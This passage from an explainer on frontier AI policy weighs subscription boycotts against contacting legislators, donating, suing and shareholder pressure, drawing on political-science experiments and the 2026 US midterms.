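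Campaigners still have reason to be careful, because QuitGPT's website invited visitors to tick boxes for what they had done, much as Werfel's survey did. Nobody has tested whether this makes people less interested in AI laws, but the remedies from the climate experiments are easy to adopt. A campaign could ask supporters to contact a legislator first and cancel second. It could also acknowledge plainly that one cancellation does very little by itself.

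The research on credibility suggests a better reason to cancel. Suppose an organiser who still pays for ChatGPT can persuade ten people to join a campaign. If the solar result carried over, one who had cancelled could persuade about 16. The six extra recruits would then matter much more than the organiser's $20 a month. The gain may be smaller, because solar panels eventually save their owners money, while people who give up a chatbot can lose time. The recruits would also have to do something more useful than cancelling, because 16 more cancellations would still have very little effect.

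Whether advocates contradict themselves by using AI depends on what they ask for. Someone who urges others to boycott every chatbot while paying $200 a month for one resembles the climate researcher with the big house. Someone who wants compulsory safety tests can use AI consistently, just as a person who wants safer cars can drive. Regular use might make them more convincing, because they know what the systems can do. If critics still object to the subscription, the advocate could explain it or cancel it, and the climate studies suggest that either would help.

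The idea of several roles carries over most easily.

| Role | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Giving up a car | Cancelling a subscription |
| Investor | Asking a pension fund to sell coal shares | Asking a pension fund how it votes its shares in AI companies |
| Member of an organisation | Replacing business trips with video calls | Setting limits on what an employer's agents may do |
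| Role model | Showing neighbours one's solar panels | Showing friends how to stop an agent from sending email |
| Citizen | Voting for a carbon tax | Writing to a legislator about safety tests |

People's influence varies much more in some of these roles than in others. As a ChatGPT subscriber, a hospital's head of IT has no more influence on OpenAI than anyone else on the $20 plan. At work, the same person may decide whether an agent can change thousands of patients' records without approval, and whether the hospital renews its contract with the lab.

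## What users can do as voters, constituents and donors

Someone with no say over an employer's AI contracts can still vote, write to a legislator, join a campaign or give money. Political scientists have tested some of these acts on real legislators, so there is better evidence about them than about cancelling a subscription, although none of the experiments concerned AI.

### How a message reaches a legislator

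In a US congressional office, a junior staffer usually reads a message first. They check that the writer lives in the district, record the subject and the writer's position, and send a standard reply. The legislator may see only a count of messages for and against, plus a few letters that staff chose to pass on. The legislator weighs these against the party's position, interest groups and their own opinion before deciding whether to vote for a bill or cosponsor it (publicly sign on as a supporter).

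*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey that asked senior congressional staff what influences their offices. They ranked visits from constituents first, followed by individual messages, lobbyists and form letters, though most said even form letters had some influence. Staff have an obvious reason to say that voters matter, and lobbyists told the post's author the opposite.

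In *Contacting your legislator?* (2023), Daniel Bergan, who teaches communication and public policy at Michigan State University, advises people to cite their sources. A message about AI might read, "I'm a nurse in Toledo. Please support independent audits of the largest AI developers, and oppose any clause that stops Ohio from enforcing its own rules," followed by a link to a news report on OpenAI's July incident. The office can see from these requests how the sender wants the legislator to vote, which it couldn't learn from a general plea such as "Please stop dangerous AI."

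### Experiments on real legislators

Bergan and a colleague, Rick Cole, tested the effect of voters' phone calls on state legislators in 2011, while a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly chose some legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls and others to receive none (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm phoned voters in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill and connected anyone willing to support it to their legislator's office. Legislators chosen to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

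Extra calls made no detectable difference. If 22 calls raise the chance of a yes vote by 12 points, they produce one extra vote for every 183 calls, compared with one for every 542 if 65 calls have the same effect. A caller may therefore achieve most on a bill that few others have noticed, whereas a customer who leaves in protest has the best chance of making the difference when many others are leaving too. The experiment didn't measure the effect of a single call, because no group had a target between 0 and 22. The forum post also describes Bergan's earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where about three messages per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points, though each of those legislators represents only about 3,000 people.

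Messages may work partly because legislators don't know what voters think. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

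A later attempt to inform legislators was less successful. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked became no better at judging local opinion. The results may differ because the New Mexico legislators received figures for proposals they were about to vote on, while the later group had to look up more general ones. This suggests putting the main point in the message instead of behind a link.

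Who sends the message also seems to matter. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), three lobbyists gave randomly chosen state legislators expert information about pending bills and budget items. The lobbying did not increase legislators' public support for these proposals in any of the four experiments. One of the lobbyists was a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate for veterans. Legislators assigned to him cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was to discuss, while the rate for bills that nobody discussed was 16.3%. The paper also cites a 2020 study that found no effect from calls by an interest group's staff, but some evidence of an effect from constituents' calls.

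Donors get better access than other constituents. In 2013, the campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 US House offices to each meet about a dozen of the group's local members who wanted a chemical banned. All these members had donated to political campaigns. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email describing the members as donors. The other 127 received an otherwise identical email describing them as constituents.

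| Most senior person who agreed to meet | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Less senior staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The top two rows represent 3 offices for constituents and 8 for donors, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The emails didn't say how much anyone had given, or to whom. The study can't show whether access changed policy, because the bill never came to a vote and equal shares of both groups cosponsored it. The result for constituents is still encouraging, since 43% of offices offered them a meeting with someone after at most two emails.

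### From school bullying to frontier AI

Bergan warns that calls would presumably have less effect on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. Michigan's anti-bullying bill had little press coverage, and neither party had a settled position on it. Frontier AI is now debated nationally, with tens of millions of dollars on both sides. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. A typical congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 22 calls would have been about 2% of a week's total.

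The forum post extrapolates from the state experiments to Congress. It multiplies the change in each legislator's chance of voting yes per message, the number of legislators, and the chance that a small shift in votes changes the outcome. By this estimate, it takes 17,000 messages to change one outcome in Michigan. After an adjustment for population and for how much attention Congress gets, the figure for a federal bill is 2.2 million, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. At 2.2 million, one message would be about 27 times as likely to change the outcome as a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election.

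These figures are based on two bills in two states, and the real uncertainty is probably wider than the range. They also measure the chance of changing a vote, and changing a vote lowers frontier AI risk only if the bill itself would lower it.

The experiments' findings probably apply best to AI bills in state legislatures, where offices get less mail, and to those details of a federal bill that voters rarely mention. For example, a member of Congress may have received 5,000 messages about data centres and none about whether a lab should choose its own auditor.

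### What voters decided in November 2026

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

One vote is much more likely to decide an election in a small town than a national one. If 2,000 people vote and the expected result is an even split, give or take five points, a single vote has about a 1 in 250 chance of deciding it. The chance is far smaller where most neighbours already agree, as they seem to have done in many of these places.

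Most of these voters weren't trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A developer could meet all these objections by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and fitting better filters, and still train the same model there.

Even so, the measures could affect frontier AI by making computing power scarcer. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. If one town refuses a project, the next county may accept it, which would almost completely offset the refusal. A state-wide ban is harder to avoid, though the company can build in another state or abroad. A delay would lower the risk only if labs or governments used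 the time to improve safety.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people named other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. The poll can't show which view is right, because it grouped AI with data centres and voters could name several major factors.

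According to Gage, campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate spent a total of $72.3 million, of which groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million.

| Group | Who is behind it | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which wants light national rules | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Lost its main competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
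| Public First, which wants binding safety rules | Anthropic, its staff and others | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together, which opposes the industry's political influence | Democratic campaigners | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, which has the same aim | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

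Party affiliation explains most of this apparent triumph for the industry's critics. Of the nine Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The last two groups opposed ten people in total, counting once the Ohio senator they both targeted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

In June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Party can't explain that result, since both candidates were Democrats. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race although the White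 House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). These two races suggest that supporting AI rules doesn't ruin a candidate in either party, but they don't show that it wins elections.

### Proposals for the new Congress

The Democratic majorities take over in January 2027. They can open investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim expected Democrats to have about 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump has resisted stricter oversight and could veto a bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. On Hashim's most optimistic count, Democrats would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate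 and 29 in the House to reach those numbers.

Bills from the old Congress expire when the new one begins, so a constituent who writes in December should ask whether the legislator will back a new version.

The most modest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with bipartisan support. It would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors argue that one national standard would protect the public without making companies follow a different law in every state. They also argue that smaller developers should face lighter requirements.

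The bill grew out of a broader draft, published in June, that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The critics have a strong point about timing. If a federal law cancels California's rules before the federal law's own auditors start work, the public is less protected in between.

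In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This addresses risks inside the labs, which customers never see. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new company can, but a rule that delays only the strongest models would mainly slow the leading labs, including Anthropic. Campaigners who want a full halt object that Amodei opposes a general pause.

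The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest, because it would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill in September, with support from some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Supporters argue that if nobody knows how to control such a system, nobody should build it and rely on tests to catch every problem.

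The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the term covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In November, *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, made the fair objection that this might already include models people use at work. It also reported that Casar's priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban is easier to defend, but labs already use AI for much of their programming, so lawmakers would have to distinguish ordinary programming help from recursive self-improvement.

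Opponents of all these proposals argue that strict rules entrench big companies and help China overtake the United States. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban included international agreements and export controls in the bill to address the concern about China. Like Marcus's boycott, this solution works only if China agrees.

The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass within the first few months of 2027. That depends heavily on Trump, who would have to sign something he has so far opposed. Constituents of Republicans who might break with him probably have the most influence, because lobbying a Democrat who already supports a bill doesn't gain it another vote.

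### Campaigns that may have changed a law

In 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. PauseAI's American branch asked its supporters to write to their representatives, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had also opposed it, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. The June draft contains a three-year version, so campaigners may have to defeat the proposal more than once.

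In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs politicians and runs an online tool for writing to them. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that a small organisation can get politicians to take a public position. But ControlAI's staff met many of them in person, so it is unclear how much the letters contributed, and signing a statement commits a politician to much less than voting for a law.

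The clearest European case concerns privacy rather than frontier AI. In 2025, a Danish software engineer built a website that helped people email politicians about a proposed EU law on scanning private messages for child abuse images. Politicians in Brussels received a flood of emails. Germany came out against compulsory scanning that October, and Denmark, which was leading the negotiations, dropped the requirement. Messaging companies and security experts had fought the proposal for years, so here too the emails were only part of the pressure.

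All of these campaigns asked politicians for something specific, and the two that preceded a change in a bill were trying to stop a clause. Getting Congress to pass a new safety law is harder, because opponents only need to block it at one stage.

### Protest and lawsuits

Protests can affect elections as well as companies. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with similar places that stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies, and Republicans did better there in the 2010 elections. Rain falls regardless of local politics, so the rallies probably caused some of the difference. The Tea Party also had local groups that kept working afterwards, which a single march outside a lab may not produce.

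In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers. A win could affect several labs at once, but the court would have to grant a very broad remedy for a harm that hasn't happened yet. Users can help mainly by funding such cases or keeping good records of misbehaviour that lawyers could use.

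### What a small donation can do

Donations pay other people to work on the problem full-time, so a donor doesn't need to persuade a lab or a legislator personally. If a safety researcher costs $150,000 a year, $240 pays for about three hours of work. The same amount might let a local group hire a hall and train a dozen constituents to meet their representative.

Changing the outcome of one vote through advocacy costs $58 million in Congress and $3.1 million in California, according to the forum post's rough model.

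| Where | Chance that $240 changes an outcome | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 2 million |
| California | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000 |

The top of each range is more than 100 times the bottom, and the ranges don't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. Most of the cost in the model is the value of volunteers' time, which a cash gift can't simply buy.

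The value of research is even harder to estimate. The post favors spending $30 million on passing a federal safety law over spending it on additional alignment research, but acknowledges that this isn't an obvious choice and doesn't estimate what the research would achieve. A useful method for detecting deception in AI could help every lab, but donors often can't tell whether the project they are funding will produce anything useful.

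Small gifts probably matter most to groups without rich backers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so another $240 would add only one part in 167,000 to that sum. A watchdog that refuses money from labs has fewer sources of funding, and its independence may make it more willing to criticise all the labs. Before giving, a donor can ask what the group would do with extra money and what it has stopped doing for lack of it. If the group has no clear answer, another may need the money more.

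### Why small shareholders have little say at Anthropic

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, but the trust and the founders keep control of the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they could block a proposal to slow training even if every other shareholder supported it.

Buying Anthropic shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company. Selling them in protest lowers the price only if many others also sell, and then someone who cares less about safety may buy them more cheaply.

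Large investors can do a little more, because company managers who may want to sell more shares have a reason to listen to them. A saver could ask a pension fund to press Anthropic for the results of its outside evaluations. The fund can't outvote the founders, but it can make the request publicly and refuse to buy shares the next time the company needs money.
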